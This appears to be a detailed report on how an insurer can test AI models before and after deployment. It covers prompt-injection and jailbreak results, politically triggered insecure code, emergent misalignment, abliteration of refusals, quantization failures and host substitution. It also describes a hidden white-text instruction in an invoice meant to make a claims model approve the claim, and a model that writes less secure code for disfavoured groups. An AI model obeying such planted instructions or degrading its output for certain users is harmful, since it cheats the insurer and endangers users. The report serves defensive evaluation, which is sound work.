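Some differences between languages are far too large to be chance. In CAISI's tests of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points for questions in Chinese and 7% for questions in English. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) found a larger split in Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, an American model from NVIDIA. When asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.91 in Simplified Chinese, 0.06 in Traditional Chinese and 0.03 in English. NVIDIA had disclosed that it tested for unwanted bias only in English.

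Test results also depend on what the test counts. Human reviewers in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) classed 94% of Qwen's Chinese-language answers to politically sensitive questions as propaganda. A test that counted only refusals would have missed them. Few insurers will ask their claims model about Taiwan, but if a model's answers on one subject depend this much on language, its answers on other subjects may too. *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek produced riskier code when the prompts were not in English.

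### Misuse tests and the record

The 3/n bound does not apply to attacks, because an attacker chooses the input. A claimant might use white text on an invoice to hide an instruction to approve the claim. When the target is an agent, security researchers call this agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection. The insurer can plant such instructions in test invoices, starting with published attacks.

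Testing a model against published attacks is only a start. In CAISI's simulated office, none of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 through emails, calendar entries or documents. CAISI then used an automated system that kept refining its attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. Similarly, in an older CAISI test, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks well but did much worse against attacks designed for it. The insurer, or a specialist it hires, should therefore rewrite the failed attacks and try again.

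The wording of a misuse test also affects the result. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that stated no such purpose and involved building a working attack on software.

The insurer records what it tested: the snapshot of the rented model, the hash of the invoice model, the prompts, the chat template, the settings and the test claims. A pass applies only to that combination, so a change to any part calls for another test. For a downloaded model, it is also worth reproducing one of the developer's published scores first, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, because a mismatch can expose a faulty installation.

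### Weaknesses that headline scores hid

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. With a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

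The announcement was openly political, quoting the US Commerce Secretary's description of reliance on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes uncensored models, called the evaluation a hit piece and pointed out that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware. Hartford is right about that, and being easy to hijack is a different fault from being malicious. One of the four American models that CAISI compared with DeepSeek was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, so the complaint that it included no other open models is wrong, though a fairer comparison would have included more of them.

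Hartford also objects that outsiders cannot reproduce CAISI's private benchmarks. That is a real cost, but public benchmarks leak into training data. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, the model was roughly level with leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report. It did much worse on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language:

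| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

DeepSeek may have trained on the public questions, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same pair of scores, so PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. The effect on a buyer is the same either way, because the gap was 7 percentage points on the public test and 34 on the private one.

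CAISI's later work also shows why it is risky to judge a model by its country of origin. GLM-5.2 did well against public hijacking attacks in tests published less than a year after DeepSeek's poor results. Z.ai had published no results on hijacking, cyber capabilities or safeguards, so an operator relying on the developer's figures could not have told the two companies' models apart on these points.

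### Political terms and insecure code

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike looked for a weakness that no standard benchmark covers. Researchers gave models 50 programming tasks and added an irrelevant phrase, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet", to the models' standing instructions. They tried 121 variants of the phrase and ran each prompt five times, producing 30,250 responses per model. Another AI model scored the security of the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also scored.

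DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without any added phrase, and 27.2% when told that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50% because it measures the increase relative to the starting rate. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

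The Tibet figure comes from 250 responses, so its margin of error is at least 5 points either way. It is also one of the most striking results out of 121, and CrowdStrike does not report a correction for making so many comparisons. The true effect of that phrase is therefore probably smaller than 8 points, though a pattern across several politically sensitive names is harder to explain by chance.

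*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes failing to reproduce CrowdStrike's result with several sets of tasks and graders. This is weak evidence against the effect, because CrowdStrike had left out many details of the design, the replicators had no security background, and in one version the grader marked 85% of the ordinary code as vulnerable, which left little room for an increase.

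Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran gave six models, including DeepSeek R1, the same tasks described in the language of eight industries, such as nuclear power and banking. Of the resulting programs, 11.4% were flagged, compared with 14.0% for neutral prompts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Industry terms alone seem to have little effect, but the study did not test political terms.

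The three teams also got very different figures for how often R1 writes insecure code: 1.8% in Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's study, 19% at CrowdStrike and 85% in the failed replication. They used different tasks and different definitions of "vulnerable", and in the first study R1 often gave no code. An operator can't use any of these figures to determine how often a model will write insecure code for the operator's own projects.

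Nobody has established why DeepSeek's model writes less secure code for some groups. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to do this on purpose. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line taught it negative associations with certain names, and that these affected the code it writes. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* reports deliberate sabotage under government direction and uneven training data as other possible explanations. Only DeepSeek could check its training data, and it had not commented when Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* covered the first results.

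### What each level of access allows

| What a tester wants to do | API | Weights | Weights and full training record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the model on its own cases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model without the provider's filters | Only with the provider's help | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat the test on the same model years later | Until the snapshot retires | Yes | Yes |
| Look inside the model for the source of a behaviour | No | In part | In part |
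| Find the training examples behind it | No | No | Often |
| Rule out failures on inputs nobody has thought of | No | No | No |

An API is enough for an acceptance test, since the operator cares about the answers of the system it will use. It is less useful for explaining a failure. CrowdStrike ran R1's weights on its own machines, and the model refused 45% of the programming requests that mentioned Falun Gong. Because no outside filter was present, the refusals must have come from the weights. The researchers could also read the model's reasoning, which a customer using an API might not have seen, and found that it sometimes planned the whole program before refusing to write it.

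Some testers get API access that customers do not. For their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which evaluated a Chinese model, the two institutes also used closed American models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. The publicly sold versions have these safeguards on, so the scores describe configurations that an ordinary operator cannot rent.

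Researchers who have the weights can also look for causes inside a model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a feature (a recurring pattern of internal activity) linked to alignment with the Chinese government in versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The researchers then turned the feature up and down and measured the effect on answers to 30 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square. This method can show which part of a model drives a behaviour, but not how the model came to have it. With R1's full training record, someone could test the explanation about uneven data directly by checking whether the code that mentions Tibet was unusually bad.

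### What retraining improves and what it leaves

If the invoice model fails the acceptance test, the insurer can fine-tune it on invoices its own staff have labelled. Fine-tuning is best at teaching things that examples show clearly, such as the layout of a Portuguese dental bill or the exact output format. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) cites a study in which BloombergGPT, a finance-adapted model, beat larger general models on financial language tasks. BloombergGPT was trained on financial text from the start, so the result supports using specialised data more than it supports fine-tuning.

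Fine-tuning is a poor way to keep a model up to date. If the reimbursement rates change every January, retrieval is a better choice, because staff can replace a document much more easily than they can retrain a model. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *AI Assurance* about any large collection of documents that changes often.

To measure the improvement, the insurer has to test the model on invoices held back from training, preferably all the invoices from certain clinics. If the same clinic appears in both the training and test sets, the model can score well by memorising that clinic's layout.

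Retraining can also weaken a model's safeguards, even when the new data is harmless. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions and answers raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from about 5% to about 30%. Mixing examples of refusals into the data reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began to give hostile or dangerous answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, and CrowdStrike's explanation for R1's behaviour draws on it. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models.

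Fine-tuning might also make an invoice model more likely to follow instructions hidden in an invoice, which matters more for this model than whether it refuses questions about weapons. The insurer should therefore repeat both the misuse tests and the accuracy tests on the fine-tuned model. Changing the prompt instead of the weights can also introduce flaws. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) found that models prompted to write more secure code sometimes added new flaws, most often a failure to check the data a program receives.

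Some behaviour survives retraining or editing. Many people remove a model's refusals by editing its weights to suppress the internal signal that leads to them, a method called abliteration. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* found that this left the bias about Taiwan in place, so a model that refuses nothing can still give slanted answers. Backdoors can also survive further training. Retraining can introduce new faults too, if the training examples come from a flawed model. CrowdStrike found R1's weakness, often in a more extreme form, in a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. An insurer that uses another model to write its training examples runs a similar risk.

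### Which tests an operator can leave to others

Large developers run many more tests than an insurer could, so it may seem wasteful for each customer to test the same model again. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, gives three practical reasons against in-house benchmarks: new models arrive too quickly, good test questions are hard to write, and a bank has to complete security checks and data agreements before it can try a model.

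Hudson's alternative combines public scores for 288 models on 452 benchmarks into ratings for 38 areas of banking. Each benchmark gets a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination measures how well the benchmark separates the best models, coverage is the share of recent models with a score on it, and recency reflects how new those models are. A benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of only 0.054, the product of the three. Hudson acknowledges that this penalises specialist tests that few developers report, such as a compliance test, even if they are the closest to the bank's work. Hudson recommends using the ratings to draw up a shortlist and expects internal evaluation to follow. The practical objections apply most strongly to testing hundreds of candidates, but the insurer needs to test only the one or two models it might use.

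General safety tests are good candidates for sharing, because a model's ability to help with biological weapons or break into a computer network does not depend on the customer, and testing for it takes rare expertise. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI each tested GLM-5.2's hacking skills, and both found them similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 on at least some tasks. A third test by an insurer would add nothing useful. Shared results apply only to the version the testers ran, however. CAISI ran a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warns that Z.ai's API or another company's host might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

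The insurer, however, is better placed than anyone else to test whether a model suits its particular use, because nobody else has its claims, rules and costs. Badagi and colleagues, of the consultancy Thoughtworks, give the example of a model that leads the coding benchmarks but keeps breaking a financial company's formatting rules. A consultancy has an interest in recommending more testing, but the cost here is modest compared with the possible loss. If two handlers each spend three minutes on each of 3,000 claims, the labelling takes 300 hours, or about eight weeks of one person's time. The system could lose €350,000 a year while still passing the test.

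The insurer can use published results to rule out models that are easy to hijack. But *NameTrap* found large differences between coding tools, which suggests that the insurer should also try hidden instructions on its own system, with its own invoices.

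## When a copy or a host does not deliver the model that was tested

An acceptance test covers one set of weights running in one set-up. Suppose the insurer wants to replace its closed model with an open-weight one. It tests the published weights on its own machines, and they pass. Buying enough chips would cost too much, so it then rents the model from an inference host. The host lists the model under the same name, but the hosted system may behave differently from the one the insurer tested.

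### Why one name can cover several systems

A hosted model can run differently from the tested one for many reasons. A host may quantize the model to serve more customers from each chip. It may use an older chat template or a different tokenizer, accept only shorter documents, or choose another default temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are). Some hosts add filters or watermarks (statistical patterns that mark a text as machine-written). Others have a software fault that nobody has noticed. A dishonest host can also send requests to a cheaper model and keep the savings.

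Even an unchanged model can give different outputs for the same input. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a result depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can change with how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times with randomness switched off and gave 80 different outputs. An operator that treated every difference as cheating would end up accusing every host, including honest ones.

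Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, distinguish five kinds of behaviour:

| What the host does | Example | Honest or deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the right weights in a different set-up | Other chips, other software | Honest |
| Serves lower precision without making it clear | 4-bit weights under the plain model name | Misleading, though not always on purpose |
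| Gives poor answers now and then | A few servers in a pool run an altered version | Often honest |
| Serves another model | A smaller or older model under the advertised name | Deceptive, unless it is a mistake |
| Serves the real model only to suspected testers | Cheaper model for everyone else | Deceptive |

A customer sees only the model's answers and can seldom tell from them which of these is happening. The clearest signs of substitution come from unofficial resellers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a survey of such "shadow APIs" in which about 46% failed an identity test. One that claimed to sell GPT-5 appeared to be serving GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

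### Compressed copies that do not work

Quantization can ruin a model before any host runs it. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, the download site mentioned earlier. These were all the files in 15 model lines that could write code, stated their precision and were no larger than 8 GB. Each model had to write 15 short Python programs, and those that did very badly for their type were tested on the full set of 164. Seven files (2.3%) were useless. Six solved none of the 164 problems, and the other solved six.

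All seven produced text at normal speed without crashing or refusing to answer, and some of it looked plausible. One wrote a fluent introduction, the first line of the program and a description of what the program should do, but left out the rest of the code.

All seven files that failed were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of small models, with four billion weights or fewer. Patodiya found 48 such files, so about 15% failed, although this grouping was made after the results were in. The seven files came from only three models, so they are not independent failures. The insurer's invoice model is a 4-bit version, which puts it outside this group.

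To find the cause, Patodiya rebuilt five of the files from the developers' original weights. Every rebuilt file had weights identical to those in Ollama's version, so nobody had damaged Ollama's files. Whoever made them had skipped calibration, a step that runs sample text through the model to estimate where rounding errors will do the most harm. At three of the four failing levels of the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Coder, calibration raised the number of problems solved from zero to between 76 and 113. The model's ordinary 4-bit version solved 132.

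Skipping calibration did not always break a model. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder still worked after the same procedure, so an operator has to run a file to find out whether it works. Checking a hash or signature would not have caught the problem, because these files were exactly what their makers had produced. All five files were still in the library, unchanged, two months after the first test.

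Patodiya also tested 22 popular files from Hugging Face. Two of them did badly because they had no chat template, so the software used a generic one. With the right template, they solved 98 and 101 problems, up from 16 and 18.

The study tested only Python programming, so it would have missed a file that writes good code but can no longer read Portuguese. But its short test is easy to copy. It took about 30 seconds per file, and none of the 66 passing files that Patodiya checked further turned out to be useless. The insurer could run a similar test on any new file, using fifteen easy invoices, before starting the full acceptance test.

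### Differences between hosts

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025. It used data from AI Ping, a service that listed 29 competing hosts and directed customers' requests to them. Prices for popular models were mostly within 5% of the developer's price, but speed, maximum document length and error handling varied much more. The share of slow responses ranged from under 0.3% at some hosts to nearly 5% at others, though the study does not define "slow".

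Some hosts sent the standard web code for success with an empty answer or an error message. If the insurer's software checked only the code, it would treat the failure as a valid reply, and the claim might never reach a queue.

Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, which benefits when customers believe choosing a host is difficult. This matters most for their estimate that automatic routing cut the cost of one model by 37.8%, since AI Ping offers routing. The researchers also did not check whether the hosts were running the same weights.

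Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures how well hosts run the open-weight Kimi models, which Moonshot AI develops. It sends each host 4,000 requests and checks whether the model calls a tool when it should and whether the call has the required format. These are the results for one version, Kimi K2-0905, on 15 November 2025:

| Host or software | Tool calls | Correct format | Agreement with Moonshot AI on when to call |
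|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI's standard API | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| DeepInfra, Fireworks, Infinigence, NovitaAI | 1,257–1,453 | 100% | 80% or more |
| SiliconFlow | 1,305 | 99.8% | 80% or more |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 96.7% | 80% or more |
| Volc, Baseten, AtlasCloud, Together | 1,243–1,330 | 72.0–72.9% | 80% or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |
| vLLM and SGLang (open-source software) | 1,269–1,325 | 73.1–76.0% | 80% or more |

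The four hosts at about 72% scored almost the same as vLLM and SGLang, two free programs for running models, so they may have been using standard software. Moonshot AI's own service has an extra component that stops the model from writing a call in the wrong format. A gap of 28 percentage points can therefore arise without any change to the weights. The lower agreement at Groq and Nebius must have another cause, which is not clear from the results.

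A host's good score on one model is weak evidence about its other models. On the same day, only 86.9% of DeepInfra's calls with another version, Kimi K2 Thinking, had the right format. Moonshot AI also competes with these hosts and uses its own service as the standard, though it has published half of the test requests so others can run them. Its 80% limit allows for random variation, since repeated runs of its own API averaged only 84% agreement.

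*Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's post on the vLLM project's blog, shows how an unintentional fault in serving a model can be mistaken for a fault in the model itself. On the first attempt, the engineer got 218 valid tool calls from Kimi K2 on vLLM, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot AI's API. The main cause was a security rule in vLLM that discarded a setting it did not recognise. Without that setting, the prompt lacked the marker for the start of the model's answer, and the model often just continued the user's text. vLLM also converted empty messages into a form the chat template could not handle, and rejected some calls because their labels had a slightly unusual format. After the template was repaired, valid calls rose to 1,007.

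In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI traces many of the odd scores users had reported to wrong settings, such as the temperature. It now enforces the right settings on its own service and offers hosts six checks. These include long maths problems, which expose quantization damage that doesn't show up on short questions. Running all six takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, which is reasonable for a host but a lot for a customer.

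Karvonen and colleagues compared five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with the published weights. In November 2025, they sent each host 2,000 prompts with the temperature at zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next token, and collected about 500,000 tokens per host. They then fed each answer through their own copy of the model and measured how far each of the host's tokens was from the token the copy rated most likely.

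Groq's and Silicon Flow's results were consistent with the precision they advertised, which was near 16-bit for Groq and 8-bit for Silicon Flow. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older set of standing instructions, which probably explains much of their difference. Hyperbolic's difference remains unexplained. The audit found no evidence that any of the five was serving a different model.

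### Model equality testing

An operator can also compare the answers of a host and a trusted copy without looking at single tokens. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a standard problem in statistics: do two sets of samples come from the same distribution? The operator runs the published weights on a machine it controls, sends the same prompts with the same settings to that copy and to the host, and collects several answers from each. It then computes the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

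MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] + E[k(y,y′)] − 2E[k(x,y)]

Here x and x′ are two separate answers from the trusted copy to the same prompt, and y and y′ are two separate answers from the host. The kernel k scores how similar two answers are, and E is the average over all such pairs. The first term measures how much the trusted copy's answers resemble each other, the second does the same for the host's answers, and the last measures how much the host's answers resemble the trusted copy's. If both run the same model, all three averages are equal and MMD² is zero, apart from chance variation.

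The simplest kernel gives 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. *AgentProv* (2026) uses it to compare which tools agents choose. This kernel works well when there are few possible answers, as with the insurer's queues, but long texts almost never match exactly. For long texts, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same character or token.

Suppose the insurer sends one borderline claim 100 times to its own copy and 100 times to the host:

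| Answer | Trusted copy | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 70 | 50 |
| Ask for more documents | 20 | 20 |
| Send to a claims handler | 10 | 30 |

The trusted copy's 100 answers form 100 × 99 = 9,900 ordered pairs, leaving out each answer's pairing with itself. Of these, 70 × 69 + 20 × 19 + 10 × 9 = 5,300 match, which gives an average of 0.535. For the host, 3,700 of the 9,900 pairs match, or 0.374. Between the two sets, 70 × 50 + 20 × 20 + 10 × 30 = 4,200 of 10,000 pairs match, or 0.42. The result is:

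MMD² = 0.535 + 0.374 − 2 × 0.42 = 0.069

To decide whether 0.069 is too large to be chance, the insurer pools all 200 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 100 and computes MMD² again. It repeats this a thousand times and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the results exceed, which here is about 0.02. Since 0.069 is well above that, the insurer can conclude that the host's system differs from its own copy. An honest host would fail this test about one time in 20. The insurer could instead set the threshold by repeatedly comparing two fresh samples from its own copy, which can make the test more sensitive but requires more answers.

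With only 20 answers from each side in the same proportions, the insurer would miss the difference, because MMD² would be 0.023, below the threshold of around 0.1.

In laboratory trials using 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, Gao and colleagues detected quantization and watermarks with a median success rate of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 Llama services from nine hosts, for less than a dollar per test, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. One Perplexity service was about as far from the real Llama model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. These results are too old to guide a choice of host today. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, also co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The researchers say that no host saw the results before publication.

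The test can show that two systems differ, but not which is better. In the example, the host's model sends the claim to a handler three times as often, and that might be the better choice. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between MMD and differences in accuracy on programming tasks. The insurer should therefore repeat its acceptance test through a host's API before choosing that host. Afterwards, the equality test is useful as a regular check that takes little work, because nobody has to label the answers.

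### Closed models, small changes and evasive hosts

Only the developer can run a trusted copy of a closed model. If a cloud platform sells the same model, the operator can use the developer's API as the reference instead. Comparing the two services would reveal a difference between them, but not a change the developer made to both.

IRIS, a method from Zhang and colleagues, checks whether a service is running the expected model using only text. It prompts the service for random digits or strings. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each is biased in its own way, such as towards certain digits. A classifier learns these biases from a trusted service and from likely substitutes, then is applied to the answers of the service under test. When the researchers compared hosts selling the same open-weight model, they could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. A method this sensitive will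 flag many honest hosts, so a flag is a reason to ask questions, not proof of fraud.

A host that replaces the model on only some requests is harder to catch. Suppose it does so on a share ε of them, and a share q of the substitute's answers are ones that the real model would almost never give. By the same 3/n rule as in the acceptance test, a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer takes m queries, where:

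m ≈ 3 / (ε × q)

If the host replaces the model on 10% of requests and half of the substitute's answers reveal the substitution, detecting it takes 60 queries. When the two models are so alike that no single answer reveals it, the number of queries grows with 1/ε², where ε is the share of requests on which the host replaces the model. If the host does this half as often, detection takes four times as many queries.

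Before contacting the suspect service, IRIS estimates how many queries it will need. In simulations where a substitute model answered 30% of requests, it used 80 queries and caught the substitution 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. The false-alarm rate does not include false alarms that honest differences between hosts might cause. The detection rate excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which were too hard to tell apart.

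Ventor-QTest also uses the developer's API as its reference. It sends each host 600 single-token requests across 12 prompts and compares how often each answer appears with the probabilities that the developer's API reports. DeepSeek's own service passed, and all six outside hosts of the same model differed from it. Wu and colleagues point out that the test does not show why the hosts differ. There was also little relation between the size of a host's difference and its accuracy on a set of hard science questions.

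A second part of Ventor-QTest checks for occasional lapses by having each host generate 20 long sequences. StreamLake had the smallest typical deviation of the seven services but the second-largest extreme deviation. An average over all the sequences could easily hide such a problem, which may matter more for an agent that takes hundreds of steps than for a model that answers one question.

Neither method can catch a host that recognises every test query and answers it with the real model. Requests for random digits, for example, are easy to tell apart from insurance claims. Zhang and colleagues also cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one on such tests. The DiFR audit has a similar weakness, because a host could behave honestly when the temperature is zero and cheat at other settings.

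The insurer's best defence is to test with its own claims. Model equality testing works with any prompts, so the insurer could send 25 ordinary claims ten times each over several weeks, mixed in with its daily work. Sending one claim 100 times in an afternoon, as in the worked example, would be much easier for the host to notice.

### Proof of which model ran

Some chips have a protected part that computes a hash of the software and weights the host has loaded and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. The operator can check what is running by verifying the signature and comparing the hash with a published one. If the host's software ties each answer to the signed hash, the check covers ordinary requests as well as tests. But the host has to buy suitable chips and disclose enough about its software for the operator to interpret the hash. The operator also has to trust the manufacturer,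 and for a closed model the developer would have to publish the right hash.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. The host supplies a mathematical proof that particular weights produced the answer, without revealing the weights, so the method could also cover closed models. The obstacle is the computing time. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needs 2,646 seconds, about 44 minutes, to prove one token from a model with seven billion weights. At that speed, proving one token for each of the insurer's 200,000 yearly claims would take nearly 17 years.

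A proposed method with less overhead has the host send a compressed record of the model's internal activity with each answer. Anyone with the weights can recompute the record, and in tests two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization. A host would have to run the real model to forge the record, which would cancel the savings from cheating. But the record shows only that the real model processed the text, so a host could write an answer with another model and produce a valid record afterwards.

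## When a hosted model changes under the same name

A host may serve exactly the model the insurer tested, then serve a different one a month later. The insurer's software doesn't crash, because it still sends the same model name and gets answers in the same form. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) call such a change a silent update if it materially affects what users get and the provider has not publicly linked it to a named version and a date. An announced change isn't silent under this definition, but it can do just as much damage to an operator that missed the announcement.

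The concern became widespread in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the two versions were openly different, although Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, describe the drop as happening without any version change. The drop occurred largely because the June version tended to put extra marks around its code. A person could easily delete these marks, but software that ran the output directly would have failed.

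### What a provider can alter

A provider can change a model's weights by training it further or quantizing it. It can also change the parts around the weights, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's text), the safety filters that block some requests and answers, and the router that sends each request to a server or model. Finally, it can change the computing budget, which limits how long the model reasons before it answers.

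Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had two such changes in the spring of 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March because long waits made the program seem frozen. Anthropic explained the change in a message to users, but many found the tool less capable, and the company reversed it on 7 April. On 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing had revealed no harm, it added a system prompt instruction to give shorter answers. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

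A separate bug made the tool lose its earlier reasoning in some sessions. None of this affected the API, but Fortune (2026) reported that some customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

### Aliases and snapshots

An operator can guard against a change of weights by requesting a snapshot instead of an alias. OpenAI's alias chat-latest, for example, points to a model that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the company moved the alias to a newer model three times between early May and early August 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

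Aliases and snapshots can be hard to tell apart by name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, but claude-sonnet-4-6 as a snapshot itself. Anthropic changed its naming scheme between the two.

DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists ten upgrades to the model behind the name deepseek-chat between May 2024 and December 2025, from V2-0517 to V3.2. Two upgrades in September 2025 were only a week apart, so an operator could easily have finished testing and approved a version that had already been replaced. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name at V4-Flash and announced that it would discontinue the name on 24 July.

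DeepSeek has also changed the models behind newer names. It put a retrained model behind deepseek-v4-flash on 31 July, and in September it redirected the name to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture. All these changes are in the public log, but the log mostly lists improved benchmark scores, from which the insurer could not learn whether a new version reads Portuguese invoices as well as the old one.

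### Faults that a snapshot cannot prevent

Anthropic promises in its documentation that a model snapshot's weights and configuration stay the same. It adds that changes to the router, safety filters and the software that picks each token occasionally cause small differences in behaviour.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which were set up for very long documents. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers made the problem worse. During the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. Some customers were affected much more than others because the router tended to send their follow-up requests to the server that had handled the first one.

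The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from a bug in the software that prepares Anthropic's programs for Google's chips, and it sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand, and its detailed account of the bugs is consistent with that.

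At 200,000 claims a year, the insurer handles about 550 a day. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests would reach about four claims a day, too few for anyone to see a pattern. Customers of cloud platforms were less exposed in this case. On Amazon's Bedrock, the misrouted share peaked at 0.18%, which would be about one of the insurer's claims a day.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, measures how much providers disclose about such changes. It covers nine developers that sell access to their own models and seven inference hosts. One person scored the developers on 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety evaluations, using only public documents and ordinary API access. The developers' mean score was 16.4 out of a possible 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

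| What an outsider can find | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| A public changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Documentation of names that stay with one snapshot | 5 |
| A public list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to tie the served model to its safety evaluation | 0 |

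OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking". API customers can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report does not identify the snapshot that OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest to providing this information. It says in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, though some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions. Customers still have to trust Anthropic that the API runs that snapshot with the same filters and system prompt.

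Hosts could easily provide some of the missing information. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI publishes the precision at which it runs each model. Replicate labels every deployment with a hash of its contents and keeps old deployments available, so customers can request the exact version they tested. They still have to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies.

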